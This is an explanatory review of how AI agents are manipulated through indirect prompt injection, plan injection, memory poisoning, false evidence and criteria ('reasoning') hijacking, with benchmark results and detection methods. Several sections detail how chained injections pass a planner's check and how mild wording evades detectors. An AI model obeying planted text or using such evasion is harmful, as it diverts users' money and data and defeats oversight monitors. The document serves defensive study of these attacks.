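# Detecting manipulation of an AI agent's reasoning and plans

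## How an agent turns a request into actions, and where outsiders can influence it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, reasons about it, calls a tool such as a mailbox or a payment service, reads the result and continues until it has finished the task. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, so anyone who can send an email, publish a web page or edit a shared document can try to change what the agent does. Detecting this manipulation means finding signs of it in the text the agent reads, the reasoning it writes or the actions it proposes, preferably before any money or data has moved.

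Attackers already try to influence agents through web pages and emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that target both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps, according to *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026).

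### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given step: the developer's system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a history of earlier steps. The model then writes a reasoning trace (text produced while working towards an action, also called its chain of thought), followed by either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured command with a tool name and arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model.

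A single request can trigger hundreds of such rounds. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence from an email the agent read in round two is still in the prompt in round forty, unless the program has shortened the history to save space.

The plan, meaning the steps the agent intends to take, has no fixed place in the loop. Codex has a built-in tool with which the model writes and updates a list of steps. In other cases the plan is a sentence in the reasoning trace, or just implicit in the next tool call. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spider-Sense*, put the loop into notation. Before step t the agent has a history

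h(t−1) = (I, q, a₁, o₁, …, a(t−1), o(t−1)),

where I stands for the system's instructions, q for the user's query, and each a and o for an earlier action and the observation that came back. The agent keeps or revises its plan P(t) in light of this history, and then chooses action a(t) in light of both. Every earlier observation can therefore affect every later plan and action, whoever wrote it.

### A bill paid to the wrong account

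Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account to pay this month's electricity bill. An outsider has sent the user a note, in the style of the electricity supplier, which says that the supplier's bank account has changed. The run might go like this:

1. The context holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. The model reasons that it needs the bill, and calls the mailbox search tool.
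2. The search returns two messages, the supplier's real bill for 84 euros and the planted note. The program appends both to the context.
3. The model reasons that it owes 84 euros and that the account number in the newer message replaces the one on the bill. It calls the payment tool with that amount and the new account number.
4. The bank checks the login, finds it valid and sends the money.
5. The model tells the user that it has paid the bill.

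In the electricity bill case, the agent used the right tool, for the right user, with a valid login, but paid the wrong party. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) treats an action as a pair (t, v) of a tool and its arguments. In some attacks, the agent calls a tool that the request never implied, such as an email tool when the user only wanted a summary. In others, the tool is correct but the attacker controls the arguments. The electricity bill attack is of the second kind, since only the account number was wrong. The agent kept to the user's task throughout, but the manipulation changed its belief about where the money should go. Other manipulation replaces the goal or edits the plan.

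### Instructions and data in one stream

The note can affect the payment because a model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models don't have this separation. They predict each token from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

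Developers use tags to mark which text in the stream comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels survive inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Ye and colleagues then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. For text the model had written as reasoning, the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% that it was reasoning when it had its correct tags, 83% when it had no tags, and 85% when it was tagged as the user's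 words. The style of the text therefore affected the result more than the tag did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Better labels would still not solve the problem in the electricity example, because the note arrives as an email and reads like one, rather than imitating the user or the model's own reasoning. The agent has to take facts from emails, since the amount of the bill is in an email.

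Indirect prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that an outsider can plant text on a web page or in a code repository that a model will later retrieve, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Some definitions of indirect prompt injection are narrower. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks that insert malicious instructions into data. The note about the bank account contains only a false statement, not an instruction, but it fits the wider definition because it is meant to change what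 the agent does.

### Four places to look

A defender can examine the incoming text, the agent's reasoning and plan, the proposed action, or the record of the whole run. A monitor is a separate program or model that can watch the agent at any of these points and raise an alarm or block an action.

A small classifier screens each incoming tool result before the model reads it and drops whatever looks like an injection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes this as the cheapest defence to deploy. In the electricity bill example, the classifier would have to judge from wording alone whether the change of bank account is genuine, and real suppliers sometimes change banks.

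The agent's reasoning and plan become informative once the planted text arrives. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the exposure state as the agent's context at the first step that includes the injected tool result. No monitor can see the injection before then. In the example, this is the start of step 3. A monitor reading the trace there could find the sentence in which the new account number replaces the old one, if the model writes it down and the monitor can access it. AI companies typically do not show raw reasoning traces to users.

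A check on the proposed action takes place after the model writes the tool call and before the program runs it, which is the last chance to stop the transfer. The wrong account number is visible in the tool call, but the user never mentioned an account number, so nothing in the request contradicts it. The check needs another source to compare it with, such as a list of earlier payees.

The whole record covers every call, result and reply. David C advises developers to log model inputs and outputs along with tool use, partly because attackers need practice and their failed attempts leave traces. Users mostly see only the final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which a successful attack generally had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in that reply. Participants managed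 this 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. In the electricity case, the attacker needs no extra step to hide the attack, since the agent would also say "I have paid the bill" after a normal run. A log would show that this month's payee differs from last month's, though possibly after the money has gone.

### Two test environments

Most of the measurements of these defences come from two collections of simulated attacks.

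*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four environments: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state, such as the contents of an inbox or a list of transactions, which the agent's tools can read and change. A test case combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The attack text fills a placeholder in a part of the state that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read while doing the user task. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing the 16 banking tasks with 9 attacker goals gives 144 cases, and the first release had 629 cases across all four environments. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to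 *SecOPD* (2026), with all of the growth in the workspace environment.

Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the state before and after it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report how often the agent completes user tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

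An attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves all of the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) calls this strict success and contrasts it with a relaxed count, which includes attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. Jia and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on the banking cases and measured 34% attack success by the official check. The figure was 48% when they also counted runs that met only part of the attacker's goal, such as those where the victim lost money to the attacker but the transfer had the wrong subject line.

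*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test. It assumes that the agent has already called the tool the user needs, gives it a result containing the attacker's instruction, and scores what it does next. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the "review" that comes back is an instruction to book an appointment. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions produces 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking a door or moving money, and these attacks succeed if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 steal data, and succeed only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. The paper mostly reports success as a share of valid outputs, excluding runs in which the model's output was unusable. By that measure, a GPT-4 agent followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and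 in 47% when a stock phrase reinforced it.

Every InjecAgent attack takes a single exchange, and the planted field contains only the instruction, whereas a real attacker would probably hide it in a believable review. The attacker also always wants a different tool from the one the user needs. InjecAgent therefore has no case like the electricity bill, where the agent uses the correct tool with the wrong account number. A defence could score perfectly on InjecAgent by blocking unexpected tools and still let that payment through. AgentDojo comes closer, because in 17% of its original cases the attack needs only the tools that the user's task requires.

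Old scores on either benchmark are a poor guide to current models. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed message template, on 20 banking cases with each of two 2026 models and recorded no successes, even without a defence. That partly reflects the age of the attack. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the success rate rose to 81%, from 11% with the best existing attack. Newer models are still much harder to manipulate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8. It also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

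### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Two rates are comparable only if attempts are counted in the same way. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the rates per single attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, while the Gray Swan figures are for attackers who get 15 tries. An attack with a 2% chance per try would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries 26% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because attacks almost always succeed for some goals and almost never for others. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25, whereas independent tries would have raised it to almost 100%.

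The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. A detector that flags 10 of 1,000 harmless tool results has a rate of 1%. At that rate, if an agent reads 20 results during a task and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless runs will set off at least one alarm. The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, an input filter, on an agent built on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed with no attack present from 89.5% to 54.4%.

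Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives three attacked runs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless runs 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked run scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three attacks but flags one of the four harmless runs, while a threshold of 0.55 flags no harmless runs but misses one attack.

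## What manipulation changes: the goal, the plan or the agent's beliefs

In the electricity bill example, the planted note didn't change the agent's task, but the agent still paid the wrong party. Other attacks give the agent a new task or add a step to its plan. A monitor that compares the agent's stated task with the user's request can catch a new task, but it will miss the attack if the only error is an account number.

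Goal hijacking is manipulation that replaces the user's task or adds another to it. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, give the example of an agent that should summarise a document and starts inserting advertisements as well. Plan injection alters the agent's stored list of steps while the user's request stays the same. An attacker can also plant a false belief, which leaves the task in place and changes a fact that the agent relies on. (Criteria manipulation, which changes the standards by which an agent decides, is different again.)

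### Three questions

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the agent would say its task is, what steps it lists, and what it believes. The table applies these questions to three attacks on the agent that pays the electricity bill.

| Case | Stated task | Listed steps | Believed account number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | Pay this month's bill | Find the bill, pay it | The supplier's |
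| Goal hijacking | Pay the bill and forward the mailbox to an outside address | Find the bill, pay it, forward the mailbox | The supplier's |
| Plan injection | Pay this month's bill | Find the bill, pay it, send a bank statement to an outside address | The supplier's |
| False belief | Pay this month's bill | Find the bill, pay it | The attacker's |

After the plan injection, the agent would still describe the user's request as its task and treat the extra step as part of carrying it out. The planted note belongs in the last row, where both the task and the steps match a normal run.

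*SPA* (2026) similarly distinguishes control flow (which tools an agent calls, and in what order) from data flow (which values it passes to them). The planted note affects only the data flow.

The categories overlap, because a false belief often changes the plan too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that supply false premises, from which the agent forms a plan that appears to serve the user but serves the attacker. Each action in such a plan can look harmless. If the note had claimed that customers must now register on a new website before paying, the agent would have added a registration step. If a defender then deleted the step without correcting the belief, the agent would probably add it again the next time it revised its plan.

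### Where the attacker writes

The three questions sort attacks by their effect. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, instead sort them by the part of the context that the attacker alters. They write the context at step t as

c(t) = (p(t), d(t), k, h(t)),

where p is the user's prompts, d is external data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge, including the system prompt, and h is the history of the interaction. The model gives each possible sequence of actions a probability in light of c(t), and the agent takes the most probable one. That action then changes the context for the next step.

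An attack adds a perturbation δ, of limited size, to one part of the context. The main cases are:

- direct prompt injection: (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h)
- indirect prompt injection: (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h)
- memory injection: (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ)

Some web agents start every session afresh, so they have no earlier history to corrupt. One of them, Agent-E, does keep a plan P for the current session and gives it back to the model at each step. This adds a fifth part to the context, and plan injection alters only that part:

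c* = (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ).

The user's prompt and the web pages are the same as in a run without manipulation, so a filter that screens only the prompt and pages cannot detect the manipulation, at least until the altered plan leads the agent to a different page.

The formula locates the attacker's text but doesn't show what the text will change. Patlan and colleagues used plan injection to plant false facts, steer opinions, insert advertisements and steal private data. Shahriar and colleagues found the same mismatch between entry point and effect in the wider literature. Memory poisoning, for example, enters through a query or a write to memory and influences the choice of action much later. In the 78 attack papers where they could locate the point of failure, the agent's reasoning failed in 54, its choice of action in 41 and its planning in 7 (some papers count more than once). Attacks on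 planning have therefore been studied much less than attacks on reasoning.

### Rewriting the stored plan

Patlan and colleagues tested two open-source web agents, both built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Browser-use picks one step at a time, based on the user's goal and its record of earlier steps. Agent-E has a planner that splits the request into subtasks and a separate component that carries them out in the browser. After each subtask, the planner checks progress and revises the plan if necessary.

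The attacker in these experiments could write to the agent's stored context but could not change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the code. Patlan and colleagues describe this access as minimal. It affects only one part of the context, but writing to an agent's storage is usually harder than posting a comment on a website. The researchers suggest several ways an attacker could get this access, such as through unprotected files on the user's device, a third-party cloud service or a compromised browser extension. They also cite a database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that was open to the public in 2025 and contained users' chats. The exposed database is evidence that outsiders can sometimes reach such stores, but not that anyone has rewritten a plan in one.

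They compared injected steps with three levels of connection to the user's task. An unrelated step has no connection to the task. A task-aligned step shares its subject, such as promoting a grocery app during a recipe search. A chained injection adds intermediate steps that lead from the user's task to the attacker's aim.

The first benchmark tested Agent-E on four kinds of attack, with 15 cases of each and five runs per case. When the user asked for an opinion, unrelated injections succeeded 70.7% of the time and task-aligned ones 94.7%, even when the planted opinion was absurd. For factual questions, the success rates were 0% and 18.7%. Task-aligned advertisements succeeded 78.7% of the time. Attempts to steal private data succeeded 0% of the time with unrelated steps, 35.6% with task-aligned steps and 53.3% with chained ones.

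The gap between opinions and facts probably comes from the evidence the agent finds as it works. A web search will contradict a false claim about which country has the most people, but it can't settle which gadget has been the most influential. By this reasoning, the supplier's account number is more like an opinion because, although it has a correct value, the agent has read nothing that would show the newer number to be false.

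The second benchmark used 45 ordinary web tasks, and the attacker always tried to obtain the user's name, date of birth and address. With no defences, prompt injection and plan injection each succeeded more than 80% of the time on both agents. Patlan and colleagues then put tags around web content, with a statement that it was data, and added safety guidelines to the system prompt. These defences made prompt injection much less successful. A single chained injection into stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use. On Browser-use, injected steps unrelated to the task also worked 19% of the time. The tags could hardly have helped against plan injection, because the injected steps never passed through a web page.

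The attacker that achieved these rates was well informed. In the second benchmark, a language model read the agent's progress so far before writing each injection, so the attacker could read the stored context as well as write to it. Early tests suggested that stronger reasoning models would resist better, but Patlan and colleagues did not fully evaluate those models.

### Why a plausible step passes the planner's check

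Agent-E's planner compares the steps of its plan with the user's request and rejects those that clearly don't belong, which is why unrelated attempts to steal data failed. A chained injection gets around this check by giving each step a reason. In one example, the user wants a recipe. The altered plan has the agent also search for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send the address to an outside site. Each step seems to follow from the one before, but sending the address doesn't help the user get a recipe.

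The planner checks whether a step could plausibly be part of a plan for the request. It has no record of which steps it wrote, so injected steps look like its own. A stricter check would test whether the request requires the step, but this is hard to apply because useful agents routinely take steps their users never mentioned, such as searching a mailbox to find a bill. Some defences therefore compare the agent's actions with a reference plan made from the user's request before the agent reads anything else.

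Patlan and colleagues measured how close the injected text was in meaning to the user's task and to the attacker's aim. Chained injections were fairly close to both, while unrelated ones were far from the task. This fits the explanation, but the analysis covered only a fifth of the tasks. It also doesn't establish that closeness in meaning causes the planner to follow the injections.

More recent results are similar. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with attacks that aim for a nearly correct answer. For example, if a user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the attacker tries to get an otherwise accurate announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. With three attempts per case, these attacks succeeded more often than a baseline with fixed targets on every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points on language tasks. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model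 trained to resist prompt injection, they succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the baseline. Gong and colleagues generated these attacks from a correct answer to each task, so the instructions probably suited the task better too, and this better wording may explain some of the difference.

An attacker can also change a plan without access to storage. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) placed text in ordinary web content such as comments and advertisements, and presented it as help with the user's task. The agents treated it as guidance and updated their plans. Across four web agents and nine kinds of harm, including leaked passwords and an activated camera, the attacks had success rates of 80% to 100%. In the notation above, this is indirect prompt injection because the attacker altered d, even though the plan changed as a result. Access to the stored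 plan matters most when the developer has protected the agent against text from web pages, as in the second benchmark from Patlan and colleagues.

### Memory that outlasts the session

An altered plan in Agent-E disappears when the session ends. Many agents also keep memory between sessions, and an attacker who tampers with it can affect the user's future tasks.

The attacker doesn't always need access to the database, because the agent may write the planted text into memory itself. Patlan and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind on ElizaOS, a platform for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Planted instructions entered a conversation history that several users shared. In later sessions with other users, the agent retrieved the instructions and sent those users' money to the attacker's wallet.

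Shahriar and colleagues report success rates for two other attacks on memory. In MINJA, the attacker sends only ordinary queries, which lead the agent to store malicious records and later retrieve them while working for someone else. The agent stored the records in 98.2% of attempts, and the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. AgentPoison corrupts less than 0.1% of the entries in a memory or knowledge base. It succeeded from start to finish 62.6% of the time and reduced performance on normal tasks by less than 1%, which users would be unlikely to notice.

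These attacks are hard to find in logs. Chu points out that the planted entry looks like a normal write to memory, its later use looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. In Chu's hypothetical case, a customer support agent reads hidden text in an attachment to a refund request and stores a rule to approve this customer's future refunds without checks. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs, so someone would have to trace the rule back to the attachment to discover the attack. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions.

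Memory can also hide where text came from. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) considers defences that limit what text from untrusted sources can do. If an agent copies a rule from an untrusted document into its memory, it may treat the rule as trusted guidance in a later session. In the electricity bill attack, if the agent had saved the new account number as the supplier's, it would pay the attacker every month, and a check against the saved details would approve each payment.

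### False evidence without an instruction

The note about the bank account contains no instruction, so a detector that looks for commands could easily miss it. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading evidence affects agents that do security work. One of their examples is a forged log entry that records a problem as fixed. The entry could end an investigation without telling the agent to stop.

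Their experiments used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent must find a weakness in a small website and retrieve a secret string called the flag. Each puzzle had a clean version and versions with one added trap, such as a decoy page or a false sign of success. The weakness, the route to the flag and the flag checker were the same in every version of a puzzle, and nobody warned the agents about traps. Some traps included a suggestion to visit a page, while others contained only misleading information.

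Six models attempted 11 clean puzzles and captured 41% of the flags. Golinelli and colleagues then tested 14 traps on three of the models and a smaller selection on GPT-5, with five runs for nearly every combination. They reported results for the five puzzles that the models solved most often.

The effect on success varied greatly between models. Under the two most damaging families of trap, GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of the flags it had captured on the clean versions, whereas Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. The traps wasted effort more consistently. Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns. A page with a false sign of success added 39 turns to one puzzle that normally took Gemma about 10, though Gemma still solved it in all five runs. On a different puzzle, the same trap reduced DeepSeek-V4 Flash's successes from five in five runs to two.

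Golinelli and colleagues call one of the two most damaging families "goal hijack" because its traps steer the agent towards a decoy objective, such as a fake administration page. Many of these cases are false beliefs by the three questions above. An agent on the fake page may well still say its task is to find the flag, and be wrong only about where the flag is.

DeepSeek visited decoys most often, in 57% of runs with a trap, and solved the puzzle about as often when it visited one (87%) as when it did not (85%). GPT-OSS solved the puzzle in 28% of the runs in which it visited a decoy and 65% of the others. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that recovering from a false lead matters more than avoiding it. That seems plausible, but an agent that is already struggling may be more likely to try a decoy,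 which would produce some of the same pattern.

A visit to a decoy also doesn't prove that the agent believed it was real, since an agent might open the page to check. The study had no control with harmless added text, so some of the extra effort may come from having more to read.

### Why a bad first plan persists

An agent that repeatedly checks its work has several chances to discover a false belief. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each chance helps. The researchers built 112 tasks in 16 domains, such as deciding whether a financial product suits a cautious investor. An outsider had altered some of the material to favour one conclusion, and the agent's tools could return evidence against that conclusion. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and used four methods of revising a plan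 after feedback.

The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the plans that the attack had misdirected. The second round corrected 13% of the remaining plans, and the third corrected only 7% of those still left. About 44% therefore stayed uncorrected (0.54 × 0.87 × 0.93), which matches the 43.5% of cases in which the attack determined the final decision.

Zang and colleagues intervened in individual rounds to test whether later rounds do worse simply because the easy cases have already gone. When they forced the wrong direction to survive the first round, the final attack success rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. Doing the same in the second and third rounds raised it by only 9.0 and 3.8 points. They also varied when the planted material arrived. The attack succeeded 43.5% of the time if the agent read the material before planning, and 29.9% if it first appeared after the third round,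 with the same number of feedback rounds remaining. Material that shapes the first plan therefore has an advantage over material that arrives later.

Part of the reason is that the agent keeps rereading its own earlier reasoning. When Zang and colleagues replaced the earlier passages that supported the attacker's conclusion with neutral text, the attack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 27.2%. The available evidence mattered more. The attack succeeded 58.8% of the time when the tools returned no evidence against the attacker's conclusion, 43.5% when the agent had to search for that evidence and did not reliably find it, and 18.3% when the agent received all of it.

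They also wrote first plans with different degrees of bias. A mildly biased plan, which favoured the attacker's conclusion but kept the proper criteria, led to that conclusion 45.1% of the time. A strongly biased plan did so 37.4% of the time, apparently because it conflicted more obviously with the task. Similarly, in chained plan injections, the steps that passed the planner's check were those that fitted the task.

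One possible remedy is to remove the free-form reasoning from the agent's history after every round, while keeping the steps, tool calls and evidence. In a preliminary test on one type of agent, this reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 82% to 35%. The planted material can still mislead the agent in the first round, but the agent no longer sees its own earlier arguments when the contrary evidence arrives.

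### Honest mistakes

Manipulation can't be defined by its effect alone, because an honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the electricity supplier really has changed banks, and an employee mistypes the new account number on the company's website. The agent reads the page and pays the wrong account. Its task, steps, false belief and payment are all the same as in the attack.

In Zang and colleagues' tasks, agents given unaltered material still reached the conclusion an attacker would have wanted in 9% of cases, averaged over six types of agent and five models. If one run in a hundred were attacked and about 44% of attacks succeeded, attacks would cause only about 5% of the wrong decisions. The true share of attacked runs is unknown, but a detector that treated every wrong decision as a sign of manipulation would mostly flag ordinary mistakes.

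Greshake and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection avoids this problem by referring to the attacker's purpose. But a detector can't observe purpose, and the wording of a text may not reveal it. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the agent should treat that sentence as content. If the user wants the agent to follow the document's instructions, sending the report is part of the job. They therefore take into account the user's task and the system's rules about which sources to trust when they classify an injection.

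Knowing the source often helps. An email that asks for confidential details about a share offering may be fine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. But colleagues can be malicious too, and systems sometimes label sources wrongly. The mistyped number came from the supplier's own website, so a check on the source would approve the payment. A detector that compared the number with last month's payee would raise an alarm and stop the user's 84 euros from going to a stranger. A benchmark would still count that alarm as a false positive, because nobody had attacked the agent.

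## Changed criteria under an unchanged goal: why input checks can miss manipulation

Criteria manipulation leaves the agent's task alone and changes the standards by which the agent decides. Suppose a company uses a language model to filter spam, and a spammer adds a line to an email claiming that only messages with active links now count as spam. If the email has no links, the model may let it through, even though it is still doing the job it was given. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, use this example to argue that common defences against prompt injection have a blind spot. Applied to the checks that screen an agent's incoming text, the argument runs:

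1. Input checks look for text that gives the model a command or departs from the user's task.
2. Some manipulation does neither.
3. Input checks therefore miss it.

Most detectors look for commands, so they can miss manipulation that contains none, but they don't always. In the most detailed test so far, a detector reduced the success of attacks that changed the agent's decision rules by about three quarters. It did much worse against false statements of fact.

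### What detectors respond to

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlignSentinel* that earlier detectors typically treat any input containing an instruction as malicious. This causes false alarms. For example, a grammar tool may tell a writing agent to simplify its sentences, which is what the user wants. Their detector, AlignSentinel, sorts inputs into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instruction. The note about the electricity supplier's new bank account would fall into the third class, which the detector treats as harmless.

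Another detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction along with the incoming text and raises an alarm if the text diverts the model from that instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that a false claim can't trigger this alarm because it doesn't compete with the test instruction.

Some detectors respond mainly to harmful wording. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on an innocent-sounding instruction planted in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave it an attack probability of 0.070, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave it 0.005 and 0.003. ProtectAI-v2 scored the same instruction at 0.523 when it stood alone. These detectors can miss even a plain command if its wording is mild enough.

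### A new definition of spam

Liu and colleagues call an attack reasoning hijacking if it meets three conditions:

- the explicit task instruction stays the same;
- none of the planted text directly commands a particular answer or a different task;
- the model's final answer differs from its answer without the attack.

Their attack exploits the fact that most signs of spam are common in spam emails but not required. An attacker's model first reads labelled emails and lists reasons for calling each one spam or genuine. For a given spam email, it then picks out typical signs that the email lacks, such as a generic greeting. The planted text presents two of these missing signs as the full definition of spam, then adds fake reasoning that applies the definition to the email.

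Liu and colleagues tested this on spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. They used each of five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, as both attacker and target. The attack success rate was the share of previously correct answers that the attack reversed. For every target, at least one attacker exceeded 80% on at least one task. Resistance depended on the task. GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attacks unusually well on toxic comments, as did Qwen3-30B on film reviews.

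The attack succeeded against Gemma-3-27B 96.1% of the time on spam and 93.7% on toxic comments. The prompt for toxic comments defined toxicity, while the spam prompt did not define spam. A general definition from the user was evidently not enough to protect the model from a more specific one in the data.

High accuracy didn't protect models from the attack either. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the attack tended to work better where the model was more accurate without it (correlation 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models do well on easy tasks by using shortcuts, and that the attack replaces one shortcut with another.

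The researchers also tested whether the attacked model still followed its other instructions. They added one of four extra instructions to Gemma's spam prompt: include a greeting and a farewell, give details of the sender, answer with a digit, or use a fixed data format. Under the criteria attack, Gemma followed three of the four instructions 98% of the time. It gave the sender's details only 76% of the time, but did so even less often, 69% of the time, without any attack. Under older attacks, it never followed the extra instruction more than 49% of the time. Those attacks specified the model's exact output, so they were almost certain to make it break a formatting rule. Still, a monitor that checked only whether the model followed its instructions would have found almost nothing wrong during the criteria attack.

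### Results against StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore planted commands. They rely on the same distinction between instructions and data as input checks do, though they aren't strictly input checks because they don't raise an alarm. *StruQ* (2024) describes a program that puts the prompt and the data into separate, marked parts of the input, and a model trained to follow only the prompt. *SecAlign* (2024) describes training a model on pairs of responses to an input with a planted command, so that it learns to prefer the response that follows the user over the one that follows the attacker.

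Liu and colleagues compared their attack with six older ones. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | Defence | Criteria attack | Best older attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | StruQ | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| Toxic comments | SecAlign | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Negative reviews | StruQ | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Negative reviews | SecAlign | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | StruQ | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| Spam | SecAlign | 55.3% | 84.8% |

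The criteria attack clearly outperformed the best older attack in four of the six comparisons. Under SecAlign, it matched the best older attack on toxic comments but did much worse on spam. Both times, the best older attack was the Topic attack, which uses a made-up conversation to lead the model gradually to the attacker's command. SecAlign's weakness on spam therefore extends to attacks that contain commands.

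*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) provides further evidence from tests of both defences on a small Llama model. Commands with computer-optimised strings attached succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ on two benchmarks, and 72% of the time against SecAlign on one of them. Since both defences failed against some commands, the absence of a command can't explain all their failures against the criteria attack. Liu and colleagues also gave no results for undefended versions of the same models, so it is unclear how much the two defences reduced the criteria attack's success rate.

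### How much of the attack is really free of commands

The planted text in the main experiments used tags like those that mark instructions and model reasoning, and it stated the answer the attacker wanted, so it could be seen as a disguised command. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the tags and the stated answer and repeated the spam test on Gemma. The success rate fell slightly, from 96.1% to 92.3%. Meaningless filler text of about the original length reversed 30.7% of answers, possibly because nonsense in an email is a sign of spam.

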